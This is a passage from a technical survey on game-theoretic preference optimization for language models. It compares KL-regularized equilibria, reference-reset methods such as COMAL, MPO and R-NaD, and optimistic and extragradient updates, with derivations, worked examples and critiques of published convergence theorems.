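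The theorem guarantees that at least one of the T main policies has a shortfall of at most ε, which is weaker than a last-iterate guarantee. It doesn't identify which policy meets the bound, and the algorithm picks one with a validation set. The theorem also assumes that the learner can solve each regularized game exactly. In practice, Ye and colleagues approximate the solution with Online IPO, and the enhancer's response is the best of four samples from the main policy.

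They also compared penalties using a 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed dataset. The model with τ = 0.1 beat the one with τ = 0.5 in 67% of comparisons and the one with τ = 1 in 77%. It also scored highest on AlpacaEval 2, with 9.4% against 6.9% and 6.6%.

These penalties are much weaker than they look because the implementation divides each response's log-probability by its length. For a 300-token response, a nominal τ of 0.1 acts like about 0.0003. The first comparison used the same preference model that had labeled the training data, so it couldn't show any harm from trusting that model too much. AlpacaEval 2 is a better check because GPT-4 was the judge and the prompts came from a different source.

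### Is the regularized equilibrium the right goal?

The main argument for keeping the penalty is that a learned preference model is, in Ye and colleagues' words, only "locally accurate". If training optimizes hard against such a model, the policy drifts toward responses the model overrates. Using human judges instead wouldn't fully solve this, because they may be unrepresentative or make mistakes when short of time or attention.

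A simple calculation shows how the penalty helps. Suppose the judge's win rates are off by at most c for each nat that either policy departs from μ. Then π_τ's true win rate against the reference is at least

1/2 + (τ − c) · KL(π_τ‖μ).

If τ is at least c, training can't make the model worse than it was at the start. The equilibrium without a penalty has no such guarantee, since it can be arbitrarily far from μ. Real errors may not grow this regularly, but the calculation gives a way to interpret τ, which should match how quickly the judge gets worse as the model moves away from the reference.

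The penalty can also keep the model close to a known safe policy. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) similarly justifies the penalty as a way to preserve the reference model's instruction-following and keep training stable. But this protection depends heavily on τ. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, π_τ can't make any response or type of response more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as μ does. At τ = 0.1 that factor is 22,000, so a type of harmful answer that μ gives once in a billion responses would appear at most about twice in 100,000. At τ = 0.0007 the factor is above 10^600, so the bound gives no protection. The limit on the average departure still holds, but it is about 700 nats.

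The argument against the penalty is that π_τ loses what made the Nash equilibrium attractive, a guaranteed win rate of at least 50% against every rival, which Liu and colleagues call "robust alignment". Chen and colleagues call the bias unavoidable for methods that rely on regularization, and Wang and colleagues object that the regularized equilibrium fails to reflect true human preferences. The bias also systematically favors whatever the reference policy already does. In the two-response game, 70% of people prefer A, but the regularized policy mostly answers B because the reference policy did.

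The two sides can accept the same bound and still disagree because they make different assumptions about the judge. If its verdicts are correct everywhere, the bias is pure loss. If they are correct only near μ, the "true" equilibrium of the learned game partly reflects the judge's mistakes, and the 50% guarantee holds only under the judge's preferences. Ye and colleagues similarly describe the strength of the penalty as reflecting how much the developer trusts the judge. The second assumption seems a more realistic starting point for current language models. Recent theoretical papers, including *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), also keep π_τ as their target.

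That doesn't justify every penalty used in practice. A developer who distrusts the judge should choose τ by measuring how much the judge's accuracy drops on responses that the reference μ rarely gives, for instance by collecting new human comparisons of them. Ye and colleagues note that developers usually choose τ by parameter search instead. If the search uses win rates according to the same judge, it will tend to favor a weak penalty whether or not the judge is accurate on those responses.

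A penalty chosen to make training converge is harder to justify as part of the objective, because other methods can stabilize training. Tiapkin and colleagues use two penalties. A fixed penalty toward μ defines the target, and a temporary one toward a recent version of the policy helps training reach it. The developer can then set the strength of the fixed penalty according to how much they trust the judge. A developer who trusts the judge completely could use only the second penalty.

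## Can moving the reference model remove the bias?

Moving the reference model can remove the bias, at least for tabular policies. With a fixed reference model μ, training converges to the regularized equilibrium π_τ. But π_τ is closer to the true equilibrium than μ was, so a developer can make π_τ the new reference, solve the regularized game again, and repeat. The penalty then fades without any change in τ, because it measures the policy's distance from the reference, and that distance shrinks as the reference is updated.

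The table shows this for the running example with τ = 0.1. Each row after the first is the exact equilibrium of the regularized game whose reference is the row above.

| Games solved | a | b | c | KL(π⋆‖π) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.12204 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 0.02108 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.00417 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.00078 | 0.014 |
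| 4 | 0.370 | 0.274 | 0.356 | 0.00015 | 0.012 |

With a fixed reference, training would stop at the second row. Three resets later the duality gap is five times smaller, and the divergence from the equilibrium is over 800 times smaller than at the start.

### Why every reset brings the policy closer

Let π be the equilibrium of the regularized game with reference μ. It satisfies log(π(y)/μ(y)) = P(y ≻ π)/τ + constant. Average both sides over responses drawn from any rival q, then over responses drawn from π itself, and subtract. The constant cancels, which leaves

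KL(q‖μ) − KL(q‖π) − KL(π‖μ) = (P(q ≻ π) − 1/2)/τ.

Now let q be the true equilibrium π⋆. It wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy, so the right side can't be negative, and

KL(π⋆‖π) ≤ KL(π⋆‖μ) − KL(π‖μ).

Each reset therefore lowers the divergence from the true equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one. In the running example, π⋆ ties with every policy, so the two amounts are equal. The first reset moves the reference by 0.101 nats, and the divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.122 to 0.021.

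Writing πₙ for the reference after n resets shows how this differs from plain self-play:

πₙ₊₁(y) ∝ πₙ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₙ₊₁)/τ).

This is a mirror descent step of size 1/τ, except that the win rates are against the next policy instead of the current one. Optimization researchers call it the proximal point method. The next policy appears on both sides of the formula, so finding it means solving a regularized game. In the running example with τ = 0.2, the proximal step lowers the divergence from 0.122 to 0.057, while a plain mirror descent step of the same size (1/τ = 5) raises it to 0.243.

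The inequality holds for any τ, so the penalty no longer determines where training ends, but it still affects how many resets are needed and how much work it takes to solve each game between them. Near the equilibrium of the running example, each reset multiplies the divergence by τ²/(τ² + ω²), where ω ≈ 0.209 is the speed of rotation. Cutting the divergence by a factor of 1,000 takes 162 resets with τ = 1, five with τ = 0.1 and two with τ = 0.01. However, the bounds on the work needed to solve each game grow roughly like 1/τ² as τ shrinks.

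In the two-response game from the previous section, people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the first reference gives A only 10% of the time. At τ = 0.1, each reset multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, so the probability of A rises from 10% to 45%, 86%, 98% and 99.7% over the first four resets. After five resets, the policy is exactly the one that a fixed reference would give with τ = 0.02. By Liu and colleagues' contraction bound, the five games at τ = 0.1 take about 3,200 steps, while one game at τ = 0.02 takes about 19,600.

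The same calculation shows that, with a fixed penalty, no response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it is under the reference model. After n resets, that limit rises to e^(n/τ). Resetting therefore removes the protection against a judge that becomes unreliable far from the original model, unless the developer also keeps a fixed penalty, as Tiapkin and colleagues do.

### From poker and Stratego to language models

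The proximal point method dates from the 1970s, and Liu and colleagues took their version from a 2004 paper by the optimization researcher Arkadi Nemirovski. Researchers on games with hidden information had adopted the idea before them. An equilibrium in these games usually has to randomize, because a poker player who never bluffs, for example, is easy to beat. Plain self-play cycles around such an equilibrium, as it does in a preference game with cyclic preferences.

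*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat et al., 2021) introduced regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD). Poincaré recurrence is the cycling that Mertikopoulos and colleagues had proved. R-NaD adds the KL penalty to the payoffs in a way that keeps the game zero-sum, lets the players learn until their strategies converge, and then makes those strategies the new reference.

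If the players follow the replicator equation, the effect of the penalty is easy to calculate. For a preference game,

d/dt KL(π_τ‖π) = −τ · [KL(π_τ‖π) + KL(π‖π_τ)].

Any positive τ turns the closed orbits of plain self-play into inward spirals, and the divergence falls at least as fast as e^(−τt). This follows from the same cancellation as the proof that π_τ is unique.

The 2022 program DeepNash used R-NaD to train neural networks for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) credits it with human-level play. DeepNash showed that resetting a reference could work at scale with neural networks, but networks only approximate the steps the proof requires.

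The other line of work builds the penalty into the update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied magnetic mirror descent (MMD), so named because they call the reference a magnet. In a preference game the next policy is

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ P(π ≻ πₜ) − τ · KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖πₜ) ].

The first penalty keeps the policy near the magnet and the second limits the size of each step. The solution is

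πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [ πₜ(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) ]^(1/(1+ητ)).

This is exactly mirror descent on the regularized game with the step size η/(1 + ητ), so a step costs no more than an ordinary one. What the paper adds is a better bound. If η is at most τ/L², then

KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_τ‖πₜ)/(1 + ητ).

Here L measures how strongly one player's payoffs react when the other changes policy. In a preference game L is 1/2, because subtracting 1/2 from every win rate puts all payoffs between −1/2 and 1/2. The step size can then be as large as 4τ. With τ = 0.1, the divergence falls by at least 3.8% per step, compared with about 1% under Liu and colleagues' bound. Starting from μ, the policy is guaranteed to be within 0.01 nats of π_τ after 159 steps instead of 631.

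Sokota and colleagues first tested this theory on four payoff tables from the board game Diplomacy and four small games with hidden information. The small games included Kuhn poker, which has 54 possible sequences of play before the end, and Leduc poker, which has 9,300. MMD converged exponentially fast to the regularized equilibria. They then used it to approximate true equilibria in small games, and it was competitive with counterfactual regret minimization. They say MMD is the first ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to achieve this.

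Finally, they trained neural networks on 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe that hide the opponent's moves. Self-play with MMD lowered an estimate of exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain. The proof doesn't cover this use because, for games with several moves, it assumes that each player updates a plan for the whole game at once, while the reinforcement learning version updates each decision separately.

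With a fixed magnet, MMD has the bias described in the previous section, so researchers usually lower τ during training to approach a true equilibrium. MMD has performed well despite the bias. According to Holeček and Lisý, it was the strongest method in Rudolph and colleagues' 2025 re-evaluation of policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly toward actions that led to higher reward. They also say that later work used MMD to reach superhuman play in Stratego.

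Their own comparison of MMD and R-NaD was mixed. MMD converged faster on small games. On 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, opponents trained to exploit each policy gained about 0.73 against MMD and 0.36 against R-NaD. On a small version of Battleship, they gained 1.02 against MMD and 1.16 against R-NaD, a difference well within the spread across training runs. The training budgets were limited, so these results don't show how much of any gap comes from MMD's bias. But they do suggest that a guarantee about the limit is of little help in predicting which method will be ahead after a fixed amount of training.

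### COMAL and MPO

Two papers brought resets to preference games in 2024. COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm), from Liu and colleagues, follows the proximal point method closely:

1. Set the reference μ to the model before preference training.
2. Solve the regularized game with reference μ.
3. Make the solution the new μ, and return to step 2.

Step 2 can use any solver. Liu and colleagues use mirror descent in their theoretical analysis and INPO in practice. The reference stays fixed within each game, while the opponent changes at every step. On the three-response game, COMAL was the only method they tested that reached the true equilibrium, both with exact win rates and with sampled verdicts.

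They prove that the divergence from the equilibrium never rises from one reset to the next, and that the policies converge to an equilibrium. The proof builds on the inequality above. The divergence starts finite and can't fall below zero, so the movements of the reference, measured in nats, have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. When successive references agree, every response with positive probability has the same win rate. If every response has positive probability, the policy is then an equilibrium. The divergence from this particular equilibrium can't rise either, so the policy doesn't drift to another one. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

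The argument needs every response to keep a positive probability. To ensure this, Liu and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. Such an equilibrium puts a floor under each probability, because KL(π⋆‖π) would grow without limit if π(y) went to zero. (The floor they print is too high, because other terms in the divergence can be negative, but dividing it by e repairs the proof.)

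They call the assumption mild, and it is weaker than INPO's limit on log-ratios. It is still unrealistic for language, because a model can produce gibberish that loses to every other response, and no equilibrium would include it. Full-support equilibria are also rare in Brandl's random games.

The assumption matters less than it seems, though. The divergence falls with or without it, and the two-response game converges even though its equilibrium never gives B. A short calculation also rules out a wrong limit in general. The condition for each new reference gives

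log(πₙ₊₁(y)/πₙ(y)) = (P(y ≻ πₙ₊₁) − 1/2)/τ + KL(πₙ₊₁‖πₙ),

and adding this up over N resets gives, for every response y that the first reference μ can produce,

Σ (P(y ≻ πₙ) − 1/2) ≤ τ · log(1/μ(y)), with the sum over n = 1 to N.

If the references converged to a policy that y beats, the left side would grow without bound while the right side stayed fixed. So if the references converge, they converge to an equilibrium, whether or not it has full support.

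Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), from Wang and colleagues, resets the magnet of MMD in the same way. They prove, without assuming full support, that each exact reset strictly lowers the divergence from the nearest equilibrium and that the sequence converges to an equilibrium. They argue that the drop has some minimum size as long as the policy stays at least a given distance from every equilibrium, so the sequence can't stall at a positive distance.

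This argument has a gap because it takes the minimum over a set that includes policies giving some response zero probability, and a reset can leave such a policy unchanged. For example, a reset does not change a mixture of two tied responses even if a third response, with probability zero, beats the mixture. The linear rate that the paper emphasizes also applies only to solving each regularized game, not to the sequence of resets.

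A larger problem is that the algorithm Wang and colleagues run isn't the one in their theorem. In the theorem, the players of each regularized game face each other's current policies. In the implementation, the opponent is a frozen copy of the policy from the last reset, which also serves as the reference. This saves memory, since training needs only one additional model. But against a frozen opponent μ, the best policy is

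π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ),

which is a plain mirror descent step of size 1/τ. If training solved each round fully, MPO would be iterated IPO with large steps, and it would spiral outward whenever preferences form a cycle with a full-support equilibrium. With τ = 0.2, the value in their safety experiments, the first round on the running example doubles the divergence from 0.122 to 0.243. Real runs may behave better, because a few gradient steps don't solve a round fully and because a cycle may not dominate most prompts. Still, the convergence theorem can't explain their results on language models.

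### How long must each round last?

No training run solves a regularized game exactly. Liu and colleagues show that COMAL still converges if the error in round t, measured as the divergence from the exact solution to the approximate one, is at most c²/(9t⁴). Mirror descent converges exponentially on each game, so the number of steps per round only needs to grow logarithmically in t.

The constant c makes this requirement much stricter than it looks. It is

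c = p · exp(−(D + 2)/p),

where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium and D is the number of responses times log(1/q), with q the smallest probability in the starting policy. In the running example c is about 4 · 10⁻¹², so the first game must be solved to within about 1.5 · 10⁻²⁴ nats. That takes around 1,300 steps by Sokota and colleagues' bound, which is feasible for a table of three numbers. For a language model with 10^470 possible responses, p is at most 10^−470, and the number of steps would itself be astronomical.

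The condition is sufficient for convergence, but a practical run doesn't need to come close to meeting it. Near the equilibrium of the running example with τ = 0.1, an error of ε nats in every round leaves the final policy within about 3ε nats of the equilibrium. Errors don't accumulate there because each reset shrinks the earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues also consider the simplest schedule, which resets the reference every K steps. They adopt it from Abe and colleagues' *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2024). They state a theorem that under this schedule the policy converges to the true equilibrium as the number of resets grows. However, their proof lets K go to infinity so that every round ends at the exact solution, so it doesn't establish the result for a fixed K.

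The result is false for small K. If K = 1, the policy equals the reference at the start of every step, so the penalty on the current policy is zero and the update reduces to plain mirror descent, which spirals outward.

Near the equilibrium, we can calculate how long a round has to be. One step of mirror descent on the regularized game acts on the policy's distance from π_τ like multiplication by the complex number λ = 1 − ητ + iηω, whose imaginary part represents the rotation. A round of K steps followed by a reset then multiplies the divergence from the true equilibrium by

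|τ − iωλ^K|² / (τ² + ω²).

For the running example with η = 1 and τ = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps per round | Factor on the divergence per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.044 |
| 5 | 1.032 |
| 6 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.621 |
| 20 | 0.063 |
| unlimited | 0.186 |

With five steps or fewer per round, the policy moves away from the equilibrium, and with six or more it converges. When the step size is small, the threshold is about √(3/(ητ)), so a smaller step size or a weaker penalty requires more steps per round. Twenty steps do better than an exact solution here because the inner path happens to pass close to the true equilibrium on its way to π_τ. A developer couldn't count on this without knowing ω.

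Wang and colleagues prove another theorem, for approximate solutions, in which the duality gap shrinks like 1/√N after N resets. The proof uses the squared Euclidean distance between policies, so the theorem covers a version with ordinary gradient steps but not the multiplicative-weights update. The theorem also allows the accuracy of each round to improve as N grows.

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý write that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD has a guarantee only for the regularized equilibrium. This is correct if MMD's magnet never moves, but the difference comes from resetting the magnet, not from where the penalty is placed. Putting the penalty in the payoffs or in the update gives the same policies once the step size is rescaled. The proximal point proof therefore also applies to MMD when its magnet moves to the exact solution of each regularized game.

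Wang and colleagues' theorems give no guarantee for a fixed number of steps per round, and the table shows that such a guarantee would need a condition on K. R-NaD's guarantee rests on a similar idealization. When Holeček and Lisý combine R-NaD with their own method, they assume that the players follow R-NaD's dynamics exactly, and they acknowledge that neural networks and sampled games violate this assumption.

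### A reference that moves at every step

Resets leave the developer to choose how often to make them. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, removes the choice by using the running average of all past policies as the reference. Each step has two parts. The policy first takes an optimistic multiplicative-weights step, which counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones. It then moves a fixed fraction β of the way toward the average:

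πₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · π̃ₜ + β · π̄ₜ,

where π̃ₜ is the result of the optimistic step and π̄ₜ is the average so far.

Pulling the policy toward the average does not shift the fixed point. When neither the policy nor the average is changing, the two must be equal, so mixing them has no effect. The optimistic step must then also leave the policy unchanged, which means that every response with positive probability has the same win rate. A fixed point that gives every response positive probability is therefore an equilibrium of the original game, for any β.

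Savcı proves that the policy converges if it starts close enough to a full-support equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, a plain mirror descent step rotates the policy's deviation and multiplies its length by √(1 + η²ω²). Mixing with the average shrinks the rapidly rotating part by a factor of 1 − β. If this shrinkage outweighs the growth, the policy stops circling and follows its average, which moves slowly toward the equilibrium. In the running example with η = 1, β must be above about 0.021, so Savcı's default of 0.02 is slightly too small with a plain step. At η = 0.1, the default is more than enough, and the optimistic step shrinks the deviation even without mixing.

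The printed proof for the slow part assumes a step that already contracts. For a plain step, the term the proof relies on is zero, but the next term in the expansion also points inward, so the conclusion still holds.

Convergence from any starting point is only conjectured, and only for small β. In larger games with a large β, Savcı found that the policy and its average could become nearly equal while still far from the equilibrium, and then barely move. Exploitability stayed at around 0.1, while the optimistic update without averaging reached about 10⁻⁷ on the same games. The largest safe β shrinks as the game grows, and the default of 0.02 was safe up to about ten responses. Even when the method worked on large games, its error fell only like t^(−1/3), so reducing the error to a tenth of its value takes 1,000 times as many steps. Resets with well-solved rounds converge much faster near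 a full-support equilibrium, where each reset shrinks the divergence by a constant factor.

For neural networks, Savcı averages the parameters with an exponential moving average, as Munos and colleagues do in Nash-EMA, and adds a KL penalty toward the averaged network. If the average updates too slowly, it pulls the policy toward an outdated version of itself, which can make the policy easy to exploit. Long intervals between resets cause the same problem in R-NaD.

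Savcı attributes these failures to the reference's maximum age. A copy kept for K steps ages from 0 to K − 1 before each reset, so its maximum age is twice its mean age. A moving average has a constant age, which gives the lowest maximum among weighted averages of past policies with the same mean age. In 40 runs of the Coin Game, a simple two-player environment, a moving average with a mean age of about 100 steps never collapsed. R-NaD collapsed in ten runs with K = 200, which gives the same mean age, and in none with K = 100.

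The two methods tied when each used its best settings, and their collapse rates over the full range of settings, 25% and 32%, were statistically indistinguishable. The running average is easier to set up, but there is no evidence that it reaches a better policy. Savcı used a fixed version of R-NaD rather than DeepNash's own schedule, and didn't test language models.

In Savcı's board game experiments, a moving reference made policies harder to beat on Connect Four but not on Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess. Savcı froze each trained policy and then trained a new opponent to beat it. On Connect Four, the new opponent won 43% of games against GARIP and 44% against R-NaD, compared with 76% against MMD with a fixed magnet and 79% against plain self-play. On Animal Shogi, plain self-play improved steadily without cycling, and the new opponent won only 25% of games against it, compared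 with 43% against GARIP and 52% against R-NaD. A moving reference can also slow training on prompts where one response beats all the others, because plain self-play with small steps already converges there.

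## Can look-ahead updates reach the equilibrium?

Look-ahead updates can reach the equilibrium of the original game without a penalty or a reference model, at least for a tabular policy with exact win rates. Plain self-play spirals outward because each step responds to the current policy, which the step then changes. A look-ahead update instead responds to a forecast of the next policy, which makes the spiral turn inward. However, convergence is extremely slow in some games, and noisy win rates do more damage than they would with a penalty.

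### Turning the spiral inward

The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then goes back to the starting policy and uses those win rates for the real step:

π′ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π′ₜ)).

The trial step is ordinary mirror descent. In the running example with η = 1, it moves the policy from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), which is 0.0046 nats further from the equilibrium. Against this trial policy, a wins 41.2% of comparisons, b 43.4% and c 63.8%. Updating the starting policy with these win rates gives (0.184, 0.470, 0.346), and the divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.1220 to 0.1175 nats.

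The two changes are nearly equal and opposite. Let V be the variance of the win rates under πₜ. For a full-support equilibrium and small η, a plain step raises the divergence by about η²V/2. In a look-ahead update, the trial step shifts probability toward responses that beat πₜ, so πₜ wins about 1/2 − ηV of its comparisons against π′ₜ. This lowers log Zₜ by about η²V, so the divergence changes by about η²V/2 − η²V = −η²V/2.

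Extragradient needs two sets of comparisons per step, one against πₜ and one against π′ₜ. The optimistic update needs only one, because it forecasts the next win rates from the last two. With wₜ(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ),

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · (2wₜ(y) − wₜ₋₁(y))).

The forecast assumes that win rates will change by as much in the next step as they did in the last one. Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning*, note that an extragradient step uses extra information, while the optimistic update uses only the history of play. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, credits Popov (1980) with the gradient-descent version.

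The first optimistic step has no earlier win rates to use, so it is a plain step and raises the divergence by 0.0046. The second lowers it by 0.0037. Near the equilibrium of the running example, where the policy rotates at speed ω ≈ 0.209, the updates compare as follows:

| Update | Factor on the divergence per step, η = 1 | Factor, η = 0.1 | Sets of win rates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1.044 | 1.0004 | 1 |
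| Extragradient | 0.958 | 0.9996 | 2 |
| Optimistic | 0.954 | 0.9996 | 1 |

The inward pull is proportional to η², so reducing η tenfold requires about a hundred times as many steps. Cutting the divergence by a factor of 1,000 takes about 150 optimistic steps at η = 1 and about 16,000 at η = 0.1. The pull from a KL penalty is proportional to η, so it is much stronger than this pull when steps are small.

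### What the proofs cover

The optimistic update above is usually called optimistic multiplicative weights. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that its last iterate converges in any two-player zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, if both players start from the uniform policy and use a suitable step size. They gave no convergence rate. Most preference games over language probably don't have a unique equilibrium, because they include near-duplicate responses.

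In *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020), Wei, Lee and colleagues added a linear rate with a step size that doesn't depend on the game, though they still assumed a unique equilibrium. They also showed that optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which adds win rates directly to the probabilities, converges linearly even when the equilibrium is not unique.

In June 2026, Orabona removed the uniqueness assumption for multiplicative weights too. The theorem requires only that every response start with positive probability and that the step size η be below 1/(3L). In a preference game L is at most 1/2, so any η below 2/3 works. The theorem holds even if no equilibrium has full support and the starting point is far from the solution.

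The hard part of the proof is handling responses whose probability is nearly zero. Multiplicative weights can slow down either because the policy is close to an equilibrium or because it is close to the boundary, where some probabilities are too small to change much. Orabona's new lemma, which ChatGPT helped find, shows that no vanishing response can beat a policy that training keeps returning to. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

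### What ONPO proves about its last policy

ONPO (Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization) is the method from Zhang and colleagues whose guarantee for the average policy appeared earlier. It keeps an auxiliary policy ρₜ alongside the one that generates responses:

πₜ(y) ∝ ρₜ(y) · exp(η · wₜ₋₁(y))

ρₜ₊₁(y) ∝ ρₜ(y) · exp(η · wₜ(y)).

Eliminating ρₜ gives the optimistic update from the last subsection. With exact updates, ONPO therefore is optimistic multiplicative weights.

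Zhang and colleagues claim a linear last-iterate rate for ONPO in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, but Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues list only an average-iterate guarantee in their comparison tables. Those tables match the first version of the paper, posted in February 2025, which had no last-iterate theorem for ONPO.

The final version adds a last-iterate theorem. If the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8, then KL(π⋆‖πₜ) shrinks at least as fast as C^(−t) for some constant C > 1. So the abstract is correct for games with a unique equilibrium, but it omits this condition.

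The proof follows directly from Wei and colleagues' analysis, so the linear rate was not new for this update. The theorem doesn't give C, which depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to one, so the rate is of little use for a training run of three iterations, which Zhang and colleagues give as typical. Their experiments also use step sizes from about 67 to 200, at least 500 times the largest the theorem allows.

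To train a language model, ONPO replaces each of its two updates with an IPO-style regression on sampled comparisons. Both regressions use the same batch, so looking ahead adds an inner loop but no extra judging.

### A linear rate without uniqueness

Chen and colleagues study the same update in preference games, but assume that some full-support equilibrium exists instead of assuming a unique equilibrium. Let L be the largest margin (win rate minus 1/2) between any two responses. If ηL is below 1/2, the divergence from an equilibrium shrinks linearly after a burn-in phase. In the running example L is 0.4, so the theorem covers η = 1.

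The speed depends on two properties of the game. The first, ε, is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the policy approaches. The second, C_P, measures how clearly a policy's mistakes show up in win rates. It is the smallest possible ratio of the largest margin against a policy, in either direction, to that policy's distance from equilibrium, which is the sum of absolute differences in probability. In the running example, ε is 3/11 and C_P is 0.275.

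After burn-in, the rate is proportional to η²ε³C_P². Chen and colleagues calculate that the corresponding factor in Wei and colleagues' bound is η²C_P² · n^(−3/ε) for n responses. With ten responses equally likely at equilibrium, ε³ is 10^−3 and n^(−3/ε) is 10^−30.

The improvement comes from analyzing rare responses more closely. Earlier proofs allowed for the policy lingering wherever some response had an exponentially small probability. Chen and colleagues show that the probability of such a response grows back exponentially once the response starts winning, so the policy escapes. The bound on the burn-in phase is still large, growing like 1/(C_P⁴ε⁶) times a constant that the paper doesn't specify.

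The theorem also gives the limit when there are many equilibria. If one equilibrium has full support, every equilibrium ties with every policy. An optimistic step then changes KL(π⋆‖π) by the same amount for every equilibrium π⋆, so the equilibrium closest at the start stays closest, and the policy converges to it. If the running example has two paraphrases of *a*, they always have the same win rate, so the final policy splits probability between them in the same ratio as the initial policy.

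(The two printed forms of the update disagree on which policy is the auxiliary one, and the first has the wrong sign, since it would favor losing responses.)

The main restriction is the full-support assumption, which is as unrealistic for language here as it was for COMAL. Without full support, Wei and colleagues' theorem still gives a linear rate if the equilibrium is unique. If it is not unique, only Orabona's theorem applies, and it gives no rate.

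### Games that make the optimistic update slow

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that optimistic multiplicative weights has no last-iterate rate that depends only on the number of moves and the number of steps. For every small δ, they constructed a game with two moves per player in which the duality gap is still above a fixed constant after 1/δ steps.

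Their players have different moves, but pairing each row with each column produces a preference game with four responses. Self-play on this game follows the same path, with the same duality gap, as the original game at half the step size. With δ = 0.01 the win rates are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| **2** | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.75 |
| **3** | 0.755 | 0.255 | 0.5 | 0 |
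| **4** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

Response 2 beats responses 3 and 4 by a wide margin and loses to response 1 by half a percentage point. One equilibrium gives responses 1 and 2 about half the probability each, and responses 3 and 4 about 0.5% each.

Suppose training starts from the uniform policy with η = 0.5. The policy soon gives mostly response 2, and the duality gap falls to about 0.01. Response 1 then becomes more likely relative to response 2, but so slowly that the two take about 1,000 steps to become equally likely. Meanwhile, the probabilities of responses 3 and 4 keep falling and drop below 10^−25.

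Once response 1 is ahead, responses 3 and 4 start to win, but they need about another 1,000 steps to recover from such tiny probabilities. Meanwhile, response 1's probability grows to about 90%. After roughly 2,000 steps, the duality gap is about 0.4.

The policy overshoots because multiplicative weights adds up win rates over the whole run, so a response that lost for 1,000 steps must offset those losses before its probability can recover. Cai and colleagues call this a lack of forgetfulness. They needed 1,000 digits of precision to simulate such a game.

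This lower bound is compatible with the linear rates. For any fixed game, the gap eventually shrinks exponentially, but when this starts and how fast it happens depend on the game. For any number of steps T, there is a game, with δ around 1/T, whose gap is still large at step T, so no single bound that falls to zero holds for all games.

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the slowness with the same variance V that governs a single step. It proves that each optimistic step lowers the divergence by between 1/20 and 5/4 of η²V, provided the steps are small and the game has a unique full-support equilibrium. When the policy gives almost all its probability to responses with nearly equal win rates, V is tiny and the divergence barely falls, however far the policy is from equilibrium.

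Their bound on the linear rate contains a factor of exp(−2Λ/δ), where δ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium and Λ is the cross-entropy between the equilibrium and the starting policies, summed over both players. For the running example, their largest allowed step size is about 0.0057. At that step size, the bound guarantees that the divergence shrinks by a factor of e every 80 trillion steps, but near the equilibrium the divergence shrinks by that factor about every 700,000 steps.

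Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends exponentially on 1/δ, and they call their rate optimal. But the bound covers only the first T steps of a game chosen after T is fixed. It doesn't conflict with Chen and colleagues' result, because a game can be that slow during their burn-in phase and still converge at their faster rate afterward.

For games with two moves per player, a full-support equilibrium and a uniform start, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the smallest duality gap in the first T steps is at most about 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. But in some of these games, the KL divergence from equilibrium stays above 1/9 for all T steps. Similarly, in the four-response game, the gap falls to 0.01 early on while the policy is still far from any equilibrium. A developer can't use the 1/√T bound to pick a language model checkpoint, because finding the step with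 the smallest gap would require measuring the gap.

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the problem. It adds win rates directly to the probabilities and projects the result back onto the set of valid distributions. A response that keeps losing stays at zero probability and builds no further deficit, so it can return soon after it starts winning. The duality gap of the last iterate is at most a constant times 1/√T, where the constant depends polynomially on the number of moves. But the projection requires adjusting every response's probability explicitly, so Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both rule the method out for neural networks.

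### EGPO: looking ahead with a penalty

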